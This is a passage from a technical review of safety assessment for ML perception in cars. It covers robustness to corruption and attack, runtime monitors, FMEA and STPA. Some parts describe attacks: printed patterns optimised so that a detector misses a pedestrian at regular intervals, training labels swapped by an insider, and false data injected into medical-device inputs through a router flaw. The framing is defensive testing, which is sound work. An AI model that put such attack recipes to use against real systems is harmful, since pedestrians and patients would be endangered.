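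*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares four recent object detectors, including YOLOv11, and all of them still lose accuracy steadily as corruption gets worse. Reported repairs gain a few points. The method in *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adds 3.36 points of average precision under corruption to a detector that combines camera and lidar. The method in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) helps in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. In the other, a pedestrian case, the score under corruption drops from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100. At that level the detector is of little use for pedestrians with or without the repair, so an assessor needs the pedestrian figures separately from the average.

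### What errors in noise reveal about attacks

A corruption suite applies random changes and an attacker chooses his, but Ford and colleagues argue that errors under the first imply weakness to the second. Suppose that, near some image, the network's decision boundary is a flat plane. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each of the image's n colour values, scaled from 0 to 1. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can carry the image across. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the plane must be

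d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Randomised smoothing uses the same formula to calculate its radius, but to rule out an error rather than locate one. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary plane is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise vector is σ√n, or about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. An attacker who moves straight towards the plane therefore needs a change about 170 times shorter than the noise. Spread evenly across the image, that change would alter each value by about 0.15 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

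The formula assumes a flat boundary, but real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of attacks on several image networks. Most test images lay close to the predicted line. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error was at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A second attack, which could target any wrong class, found an error at 0.024. The formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude for one wrong class, but the nearest error of any kind may be much closer.

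A classifier's resistance to random noise is poor evidence that it is safe from attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, successfully attacked 94.2 percent of the ImageNet photographs they gave to a standard network. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable photograph, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 2.5 percent of those photographs were misclassified after any of these changes. This is consistent with a flat decision boundary, which random noise ten times as large as the attack would almost never cross. The noise would have to be about 170 times as large to cause errors 1 percent of the time. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, random changes of the same relative size fooled the networks on about 41 percent of vulnerable images. If those networks had flat boundaries,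 the changes would fool them on fewer than one in 10,000 of these images, so the boundaries must curve.

Ford and colleagues also concluded that training against attacks should improve robustness to corruptions, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. In their own tests, an attack-trained network that other researchers had published did better than an ordinary network on noise and blur. It did worse in fog, and under the heaviest loss of contrast it scored 55 percent, against 86 percent for the ordinary network. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded from their experiments that the two kinds of robustness are independent. A few months later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found no agreement in the literature.

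Ordinary and adversarial errors also occur in different places. On an artificial visual task, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found ordinary errors mostly near the true border between classes, where people struggle too, while attacks succeeded almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could naturally produce eliminated 90 percent of the adversarial errors. For the car, a high error rate in noise is a reason to expect successful attacks, but developers have to test fog, darkness and attacks separately.

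### Four kinds of runtime monitor

Developers cannot test every condition in advance, so they look for ways to recognise trouble while the car is driving.

The simplest monitor checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain by comparing readings from a rain sensor, a light sensor and a satellite receiver with written limits. Engineers can verify these rules like any other software, but the rules cover only conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure.

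An out-of-distribution detector compares the input with the training data. It may compare simple image properties such as brightness, or measure how far the network's internal values lie from those the network produced in training. It turns the comparison into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

Uncertainty estimates use the network's own confidence, so they help only if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of its detections with confidence 0.9 are correct. Developers can adjust the confidence values after training, but in *Query2Uncertainty* the usual adjustments lose nearly all their benefit on corrupted inputs. Confidence also can't reveal a pedestrian the detector misses, because that person gets no box and therefore no confidence value. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore trains a separate monitor to predict when the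 detector has missed someone.

Statistical distance measures compare whole batches of inputs. SafeML, a set of such measures introduced by Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues, uses the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of the data below each value. Suppose 10 percent of the training images have a brightness below 60, but 45 percent of the last few hundred camera images do. The two functions then differ by 0.35 at that point, and the largest such gap is one possible distance. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes a procedure in which the system collects incoming data in a buffer, computes the distance and checks that it is statistically meaningful. If the distance is below a threshold set by the user, the system accepts the network's output. A larger distance can prompt a person to intervene.

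*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) describes choosing the threshold as a remaining challenge. SafeML can show, for example, that images from a car's camera in the evening differ from the training data, but not whether the camera has missed a person currently in front of the car.

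### How many errors do monitors catch?

A monitor that is good at spotting unfamiliar images can still be bad at preventing accidents, because a network handles many unfamiliar images correctly and gets some familiar ones wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they reject.

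In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. The second flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The third flagged last-layer values outside the range recorded for the network's correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training, and the network made an error on 20.2 percent of the images. The percentages below are calculated from the rates in the study.

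| Monitor | Images rejected | Network errors caught | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

If images were rejected at random, the share of errors caught would match the share of images rejected, and about 20 percent of the rejected images would be errors. The first two monitors barely beat this baseline, and the third does nearly twice as well. Together, the three monitors catch about half the errors, but they also reject images that the network handled correctly, and these false rejections amount to 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

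On images corrupted with mild Gaussian noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8 percent of the images, two thirds of which the network had gotten right. On images with medium frosted-glass blur, it rejected 19 percent of the images and caught 16 percent of the errors, slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

False alarms would be a problem even for a much better monitor, because the conditions it looks for are rare. Suppose the invented car's monitor flags 80 percent of encounters in night rain and 5 percent of all others. If 50 of 1,000 encounters are in night rain, the monitor flags 40 of them, along with an average of 47.5 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 87.5 alarms, or 46 percent, occur in night rain. If 300 of the 1,000 encounters are in night rain, the share rises to 240 of 275 alarms, or 87 percent. A supplier could accurately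 report the second figure from trials in a wet autumn, but it would not hold in a dry city.

An alarm that correctly signals rain may still be unnecessary. With the miss rates used earlier, the 1,000 encounters include 9.75 camera misses, 5 of them in night rain. If the monitor is no more likely to flag a miss than any other encounter in the same conditions, it flags 4.24 of the misses, or 43 percent. In the other 83 alarms, the camera would have found the pedestrian anyway. If the car brakes hard at every alarm, it creates the other hazard, a collision from behind.

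### Shifts that nobody tuned the monitor for

Developers choose a monitor's method and threshold using example cases, but the monitor will encounter different ones on the road. A common measure of a monitor's quality is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

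Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether a detector based on the network's internal values could pick out dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the values for dogs and cats overlapped. In larger networks, keeping only the most informative values improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the values that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can choose them well only after seeing the shift. Li and colleagues conclude that no simple fix exists. Their case is strongest for new classes, because darkness or heavy rain changes the brightness and contrast of the whole image, which a monitor can measure directly.

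An object's colour can determine whether a detector flags it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods on seven medical and industrial benchmarks. Most methods did worse when the foreign object looked unlike what the network was trained to examine. With a network that classifies reddish skin lesions, one widely used method had a 31.5 percent higher AUROC for red ink marks than for black ones. The study included no road scenes, but its results undermine the assumption that more unusual inputs are easier to detect. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors on covariate shifts after tuning them on new classes, and attacked images were among the hardest to detect.

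Monitors that learn to predict errors directly get better scores. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) built such monitors for a network that plans a car's path. A monitor with access to the network's internal values reached an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal values did not measurably improve it. A carmaker can therefore start with the simpler monitor, even if the network's supplier keeps its internals secret. But the training and test scenes came from the same collection, so the 0.924 may not hold in a city that the collection does not cover.

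A fairer test withholds some shifts until the end. *RESBev* (2026), which aims to make camera-based driving networks more robust, uses five disturbances in training, including fog and PGD attacks. It reports results on those and on five others not used in training, including snow, darkness and a failed camera. Developers of the invented car could test its monitor similarly by tuning the threshold on rain and darkness, then counting missed errors and false alarms in fog and snow.

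## What does failure mode and effects analysis find in an ML component?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole. They work from the bottom up, starting with one part, such as the camera network of the invented car, and following each failure until a safeguard stops it or it reaches the brakes. For a learned component, attacks and fog tests can supply some, but not all, of the entries.

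### Filling in a row

The team keeps a worksheet with a row for each failure and its cause. One row might cover a corroded connector on the radar.

1. Item. The radar unit.
2. Function. It must report the distance to any object in the lane ahead.
3. Failure mode. It reports nothing.
4. Effect. NASA's guide to software FMEA separates the effect on the part itself, on the subsystem above it and on the whole system. Here the radar goes silent, the braking computer has only the camera to rely on, and the car will not brake for a pedestrian whom the camera misses.
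5. Cause. Water has corroded the connector.
6. Controls. Engineers spray prototypes with salt water, and the radar tests itself whenever the car starts.
7. Ratings. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A detection rating of 10 means that the planned tests will almost certainly not reveal the problem before the car goes on sale.
8. Action. The team orders a sealed connector, names someone to see to it and rates the row again afterwards.

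According to NASA's guide, failure mode and effects analysis is slow and tedious, and its results depend on how much the analyst knows and how accurate the documents are.

### The risk priority number

To decide which rows need attention first, teams have traditionally multiplied the three ratings:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

(Some versions leave out detection. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) ranks failures by probability and severity alone.)

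The product runs from 1 to 1,000, and very different rows can get the same score. For example, a fault that sometimes stops the computer's command from reaching the brakes might be rated severity 10, occurrence 5 and detection 2, because tests on prototypes nearly always reveal it. A dashboard light that stays on after the car has braked might be rated severity 2, occurrence 5 and detection 10, because no test checks for it. Both rows score 100, though only the first failure can kill somebody. The product has no clear meaning because the ratings are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

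In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and the VDA, the German carmakers' association, published a joint FMEA handbook that uses tables instead of multiplying the three ratings. A team still rates severity, occurrence and detection by judgement, then looks up the ratings in the tables to get a high, medium or low action priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection, so the brake command comes out high and the dashboard light low. When the priority is high, the team must either find an improvement or write down why the existing controls are enough. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) describes the handbook as a common reference across the car industry.

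### Guide words for a detector's output

A team can only analyse failures that someone has thought of. Chemical engineers use a list of prompts for this purpose in a procedure called HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. They take each flow in a plant and apply guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse". Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, adapted the list to cameras and learned image processing. They dropped the words about sequence and added "intermittent". Applied to the invented car's detector, the words give failure modes like these:

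| Guide word | Detector's output | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No report of a pedestrian who is there | No braking, unless the radar detects the person |
| Too much | A report of a pedestrian who is not there | Hard braking and a collision from behind |
| Wrong | A pedestrian reported as a post | The car assumes that the person will stay put |
| Late | A pedestrian reported at 10 metres instead of 30 | The car brakes too late to stop |
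| Intermittent | A report that comes and goes | Braking starts and stops |
| Reverse | A person walking into the lane reported as walking away | No braking until the person is in front of the car |

Molloy and McDermid's example of "late" is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

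Many deviations are harmless. One Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which Molloy and McDermid consider unlikely to be dangerous because the false truck disappears as the car moves on. But another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could make a car slow down where the driver behind does not expect it.

Their worked tables also show how easily an analyst can get an effect wrong. The table for a radar-based emergency brake lists early braking, which annoys the driver, as the effect of overstating the distance to the vehicle ahead, and late braking as the effect of understating it. These effects are evidently swapped, since overstating the distance delays braking. The corresponding row for adaptive cruise control is correct. An engineer who copied the emergency-brake row into a new project would record driver frustration where the actual effect could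 be a collision.

### Analysing the model or the process that made it

Teams can apply FMEA to the outputs of a finished model. Rick Salay, Matt Angus and Krzysztof Czarnecki did so in 2019 with a method for classifiers called CFMEA. A classifier fails when it mistakes one class for another, so a network with 10 classes has 90 possible mix-ups. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may change little, but if the network mistakes a pedestrian for road surface, the car may not brake. A 2021 survey, *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, credits the method with identifying the failure modes and risk levels of perception models.

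Campean and colleagues start from the handbook's seven types of function failure: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. They add an eighth, early function, and separate categorical outputs from numerical ones. Their case study is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. The speed limit is a category, so reading 50 as 70 is simply wrong. The distance to the sign is a quantity, and if the system overestimates it, the car obeys the correct limit too late.

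The handbook also tells engineers to treat a wrong input as a failure of the preceding function. This rule could mislead a team analysing an ML component into attributing a missed pedestrian to the camera when the street is foggy or the pedestrian is wearing a printed pattern. The camera has not failed in either case, because its image is accurate, so the missed pedestrian belongs in the network's rows.

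The alternative is to analyse the development process. Carmakers already use FMEA on production lines, where each row covers a step such as welding a seam. In 2025 Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, extended this to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They treat model development as a production line with eleven steps. Developers request, collect, ingest, validate and preprocess the data, then train, tune, analyse, deploy and validate the model, and then analyse feedback from its use. A free template lists failures, causes and remedies for each step, and each team that uses it adds its own ratings.

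For the invented car, the rows on late data collection are useful. If fog images arrive only after the developers have trained the network, it will have learned from the wrong season, so the remedy is to specify season, place, time of day and weather in the request for data. Other remedies do not fix the problems they are listed for. Documenting all transformations, the remedy for poorly designed input features, may help someone find the mistake but does not correct it. The remedy for a badly chosen algorithm is to tune its settings automatically, which leaves the algorithm unchanged. The listed failures include a security breach while data are coming in, but no adversarial input to the finished model, so the team would have to add printed patches to the list itself.

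Neither approach comes with evidence that it reduces failures. Campean and colleagues call their case study a preliminary validation. They work through the signs on paper and don't compare teams or vehicles. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work. They report one driving case study for Salay's method and mention no comparison of failures with and without it. Such a comparison would not be hard to design. Two teams could analyse the same detector, one with the method and one without, and researchers could count how many of the failures found in later road tests each team had predicted.

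### Weak points in the data and tools

An attacker can also interfere with the data and tools developers use to build a model. STRIDE-AI, a method introduced in 2021, uses FMEA to find where this could happen. The analyst examines assets, which include training data, models, tools and the people who work with them. For each asset, the analyst lists what it must do and what it depends on, looks for defects that would stop it from doing its job, and matches each defect to a type of threat. The types come from STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege), a checklist that originated at Microsoft.

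STRIDE-AI examines a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at each station sign the measurements they send, which makes it hard for an outsider to insert false ones. But the company adds the labels later, and the signatures do not cover them, so someone with access could swap "faulty" and "sound" in the training data. An attacker might also slow the model down, for instance by moving it from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, so that its predictions arrive out of date.

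The invented car could have similar weaknesses. Someone at a labelling contractor could label people in a certain jacket as background, and every car in the series would learn to ignore them. Slowing the network would produce the "late" failures in the table above. The solar case is a worked example, and its developers did not measure whether the method prevents attacks.

### Three rows for the braking system

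Before it fills in the rows, the team has to decide how many simultaneous failures to consider. If it considers only one, a camera miss has no effect because the radar still makes the car brake, so the severity would be close to 1. NASA's sample ground rules treat two simultaneous failures as credible when the result would be catastrophic, and three as not credible. Under that rule, the team can rate a camera miss by what happens when the radar also misses. A single false report from either channel is enough to make the car brake unnecessarily.

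All three rows concern the camera network, and the ratings are invented.

| | Miss in fog | Miss caused by a printed patch | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Report every pedestrian ahead | Report every pedestrian ahead | Report only pedestrians who are there |
| Failure mode | No report during the approach | No report during the approach | False report that lasts long enough to trigger the brakes |
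| Effect | No braking if the radar also misses | No braking if the radar also misses | Hard braking; the car behind may hit it |
| Cause | Few fog images in the training data | Pattern computed to hide its wearer | Life-size picture of a person on a bus |
| Controls | Radar; road tests in fog | Radar; training on attacked images | A report must last for five images |
| Severity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 | Not rated | 5 |
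| Detection | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 180 | None | 200 |
| Action | Collect fog images; drive more slowly in fog | Train on patches; test the radar with the same jacket | Add bus advertisements to the training data |

The team uses measurements of distribution shift to rate occurrence in the fog row. Suppose the camera channel misses 8 percent of pedestrians in road tests in fog, and weather records indicate that 2 percent of encounters happen in fog. Misses in fog then make up 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.16 percent of all encounters, or 1 in 625. If the team's scale assigns 6 to 1 in 500 and 7 to 1 in 100, the rating is 6. Unnecessary braking needs a different scale because there is no pedestrian encounter to count. If the car brakes hard without reason 5 times in 50,000 kilometres of test driving, the team can record one event per 10,000 kilometres and rate that.

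The detection rating is misleading for an ML component. It suits faults that engineers correct once they find them, such as a crack in a prototype bracket. Suppose a fog test reveals that the network misses 8 percent of pedestrians. Without the test, the team might have rated detection at 8, giving a risk priority number of 480. The test lowers that number to 180, but no one is safer because the network still misses the same share of pedestrians. Results for a runtime monitor belong in the handbook's supplementary FMEA for monitoring and system response, which rates whether the car or its driver will notice the failure on the road and react in time. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined caught about half of the network's errors, which would earn a poor rating.

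Action priority does little to rank these rows. A severity of 10 and an occurrence of 6 give a high priority whatever the detection rating, and braking for nothing is also rated high. Most of the common ways to miss a pedestrian will be rated high too, so the team needs estimated rates of harm to decide where to start.

An action that improves one row can make another worse. If the team required the radar to confirm every camera report before the car braked hard, the car would brake for fewer pictures on buses, but it would also fail to brake whenever either channel missed a real pedestrian.

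### Rating an attacker

The patch row has no occurrence rating because an attacker chooses when to act and can wait for the street and lighting in which the pattern works best. Past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks, since there may be no patched jackets for years and then hundreds in the week after someone posts the pattern online.

The team can instead record how difficult the attack is, how often it works when tried, and how many cars it affects. The attacker needs a surrogate network, some computing time and a good printer, so the team would call the attack easy. To measure the success rate, testers can put the jacket on a dummy and drive the car towards it. If the camera channel misses the dummy in 42 of 60 approaches, the success rate is 70 percent for the distances, angles and lighting tested. Every car in the series runs the same network, so all are exposed. The team can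 adopt a rule that any easy attack with a severity of 10 requires action, however rare people guess it to be.

STRIDE-AI uses a numerical alternative called DREAD, which rates a threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and uses them only for a quick first assessment. A label such as "easy" is just as subjective, so the team should write its reasons beside it. The team should also consider who would want to carry out the attack. The pattern mainly endangers the person who wears it, so a more likely attacker is someone who would print it on clothes for other people to buy.

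One of NASA's sample ground rules excludes failures that result from human error. A team that copies this rule might also exclude deliberate acts, so its own rules should explicitly include them.

### Combinations, and failures in which nothing breaks

Critics often object that FMEA considers only one failure at a time. A ground rule can allow pairs of failures, but this helps only with the pairs that the team thinks of. A worksheet with 50 rows has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples, too many to work through by hand. Engineers generally use fault trees to analyze combinations of failures. FMEA also handles shared causes poorly, such as wet snow that covers both the camera and the radar. Molloy and McDermid expect perception systems to have many failures of this kind and leave them to further study. VDA (2025) lists common-cause analysis and FMEA as separate methods in its guide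 to choosing risk-analysis methods.

The other objection is that people can come to harm when no part has failed. Molloy and McDermid agree that methods built around failures do not explicitly examine whether the intended function is itself safe. The handbook partly answers this objection by defining a failure mode as a failure of a function, which can happen without anything breaking. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, some cars did not slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips. This would qualify for a row under "no", but only if someone had thought to consider the strips.

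Guide words don't help if the specified function is itself wrong. Suppose the specification requires the network to report pedestrians from 20 metres away. At 50 km/h on a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 24 metres to stop. If the network reports a pedestrian at 20 metres and the brakes work as specified, every function in the worksheet has succeeded, but the car still hits the pedestrian.

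A team can also miss a hazard by leaving a component out of the analysis, as carmakers routinely do with components they have classed as not relevant to safety. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that such components can still contribute to hazards when they contain AI. In the invented car, a small network might adjust the camera's exposure to make the parking display more pleasant to look at, and so darken the images that the pedestrian detector receives.

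The Tempe crash shows how much can depend on the connection between two components. In the seconds before the impact, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, as its developers had designed it to. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road. The guide word "intermittent" would have led an analyst to the changing label, but the effect of that change looks minor to anyone who examines only the detector. To see the danger, the analyst would also have had to know what the tracking software did with each new label, and what the car would do about a person whose path it could no longer predict.

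## What does analysing the whole control loop (STPA) add?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from how the parts of a system interact, as the detector and the tracking software did in the Tempe car. Nancy Leveson developed it from a model in which accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Unlike FMEA, STPA starts from the harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes its four steps as a path from losses back to safety requirements, then to the controls that enforce them and the ways those controls can fail.

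### Losses, hazards and the control loop

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. For the invented car, these are injury to a pedestrian and injury to people in this car or the one behind. They then name the hazards, which here are being too close to a pedestrian to stop and braking hard for no reason. Finally, they restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the car must begin to brake while it can still stop in time".

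Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, applied STPA to the emergency brake of a driverless car. They needed several attempts to list the possible accidents. They first classed a dustbin as a stationary object, then realised that the wind could roll it into the road, and finally sorted objects by whether they can move at all.

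The team's second step is to draw the control structure. The controller in the invented car is the braking software, and its control action is the brake command. The brakes carry out the command and change the car's motion, which is the controlled process. The camera network, the radar and the wheel-speed sensors supply feedback. The software uses this feedback to maintain a process model, a record of whether anyone is in the lane, how far away they are and how fast the car is going. An error by the camera network matters because it puts a false entry in that record. The diagram can also include people, such as the driver or the team that sends out software updates.

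### Four types of unsafe control action

The third step is to ask when each control action would be unsafe. Analysts consider four types:

| Type | Unsafe control action in the invented car |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The software sends no brake command when a pedestrian is within stopping distance |
| Provided | The software commands hard braking when the lane is clear |
| Wrong time or order | The software sends the command at 10 metres, when the car needs 24 metres to stop |
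| Wrong duration | The software releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the lane |

Every entry states a context, because the same brake command can save one person and injure another. Sharma and colleagues also include a separate entry for a brake command that is too weak.

### How the car can fail to brake when every part works

In the last step, the team builds loss scenarios, which explain how the harm could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the two groups of scenarios used in the standard STPA handbook. In one, the controller issues an unsafe control action, perhaps because fog has hidden a pedestrian from the camera. In the other, the controller acts correctly but the command has no effect, perhaps because the road is icy.

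Some scenarios involve no component failure. Suppose the specification requires the camera network to find a pedestrian in at least four of any five successive images. To guard against pictures on buses, the team has set the braking software to act on a camera report only after five detections in a row. The radar software ignores stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for manhole covers.

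A man stops in the lane. The network repeatedly detects him in four images and then misses him in one. Over three seconds it detects him in 72 of 90 images, but the software's count of consecutive detections never gets past four. The radar ignores him. The car does not brake, even though every part has met its specification.

An FMEA team might have listed intermittent detection as a failure mode of the network and then removed it, because the specification permits one miss in five images. The fault arises from the combination of that requirement and the software's rule for braking, which different people probably wrote. The team could let the software brake after four detections in any five images. Intermittent false detections would then also trigger the brakes, so the team would have to repeat its tests for unnecessary braking.

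### Adding an attacker

STPA-Sec, a variant for security, keeps the same steps and adds deliberate acts to the possible causes. Sharma and colleagues considered separate safety and security reports but combined them because the two kinds of problem were so closely linked. For example, a false speed reading can cause a collision whether a sensor broke or somebody forged the signal.

To find causes, Sharma and colleagues examine four blocks of the loop (sensors, controller, actuator and controlled process). For each block, they ask whether information could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed, and whether the reason could be spoofing, component failure, an unmet electrical requirement or a communication failure. This gives 64 combinations. They mention poor image processing elsewhere, but none of the four reasons covers ordinary error or distribution shift, so a team analysing an ML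 component should add both to the list.

Testers can use the loss scenarios to work out what an attack has to achieve. To exploit the scenario with the man in the lane, an attacker needs the network to miss him in only one of every five images. Testers should therefore optimise a printed pattern for regularly spaced misses, put it on a stationary dummy, and record the longest unbroken run of detections. If the network is still correct in 80 percent of images, the pattern would look weak in a robustness table, yet it could disable the camera channel.

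Testing the other unsafe control actions requires different attacks. For brakes that release too soon, testers need a pattern that works only at close range, and they should start the test with the car already braking. For brakes that engage too late, testers can send the software a falsely low speed so that it calculates too short a stopping distance, which a team attacking only the neural network would not try.

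### Attacks on medical devices

The most detailed work of this kind on real ML products concerns medical devices. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues manually studied 15 devices authorised by the FDA, the American regulator. They judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds a model false inputs while it is in use. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death.

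One example is d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. The hazard is dangerously low blood sugar, and the unsafe control action is injecting too much insulin. A tool for analysing the control loop produced a nine-step scenario in which an attacker enters the patient's home network through a flaw in the router and alters glucose readings on their way to the server. The model then recommends too high a dose. The attacker has not tampered with the model, and testing the app alone would not reveal the flaw in the router.

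Mitra and colleagues based their count on published vulnerabilities and device descriptions, and they report no attack on an actual device. They also had to guess which learning method several of the products used. The 11 devices are therefore candidates for testing.

In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated more of the work. Their tool searches a device's documents for the technologies it uses and retrieves up to ten recent entries for each from a public list of security flaws. It then uses a language model to identify the flaws that could let someone inject false data and to write an attack scenario for each. They tried it on five FDA-cleared devices, including d-Nav and software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

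The tool retrieved 165 flaws and marked 57 as relevant. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked these 57 by hand and confirmed 36, or 63 percent. They also checked 22 of the 108 flaws that the tool had rejected and found no mistakes, but the sample is so small that the tool could still have wrongly rejected about a dozen relevant ones. The tool also cannot find flaws older than the ten most recent entries.

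The tool wrote 36 scenarios for the 36 confirmed flaws. Two other language models judged them, and a scenario passed only if both accepted every step. Of the 36 scenarios, 32 passed, or 89 percent. The reported accuracy of 95.3 percent is higher because it is an average over the five devices. Four of them scored 100 percent, while the retinal software, which accounted for 17 scenarios, scored 76.5 percent. The judges checked whether each scenario fitted the device and the flaw, but nobody reports having carried out the attacks. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review.

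### Extending the loop to training

A control diagram of the finished car leaves out the decisions made in developing its network. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and 29 of them modelled only the system in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and also models the layers inside the network.

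One STPA analysis of an emergency brake that learns by trial and error from rewards includes the developer as a controller and lists "incomplete reward function design" as an unsafe control action. If the developer rewards the system for avoiding collisions but forgets a secondary goal, the trained brake may send the wrong commands. Ordinary STPA of the car in operation would show the wrong command but not the design decision that led to it.

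The analysis of layers is less convincing. Its entries include the possibilities that a layer may extract too little information because its filter is too large, and that the network's estimate of future reward may differ from the true value. These are general weaknesses of neural networks, and the remedies, such as more varied training data, are also general. An engineer could not use them to tell when the brake is safe enough.

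Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but their comparison consists of their own ratings. They rate STPA as covering hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as covering them "comprehensively", without counting hazards or asking other analysts to try both methods. They also rate DeepSTPA higher in cost and difficulty.

### Help from language models

STPA takes a lot of expert time, so Hong and colleagues propose that language models do some of the listing while people make the judgements. For an app that recommends walking trails, they used GPT-4o to help list 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Identifying hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards under human supervision, leaving 50, and the researchers designed controls for three of them.

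Some results were useful, such as the hazard that the app recommends a trail during dangerous conditions. Others, such as a lack of personalisation, are product shortcomings that would only distract a team trying to prevent injuries. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the model, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis.

There is little evidence about what the models leave out. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) applied STPA with ChatGPT to emergency braking and other systems and, according to Hallajiyan and colleagues, found that experts have to intervene. Hong and colleagues did not compare their list with one written by experts. In the SAMD results, 21 of the 57 marked flaws were irrelevant, but the check for missed flaws covered only 22 entries, so the results measure false alarms much better than omissions.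 A better test would give a model a description of a real system written before an accident and check whether the model lists what later happened. The accident would have to be recent, or reports of it might be in the model's training data.

### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

The comparisons support a weaker claim than the one Sharma and colleagues repeat from Leveson, that STPA finds all the causes other techniques find, and more.

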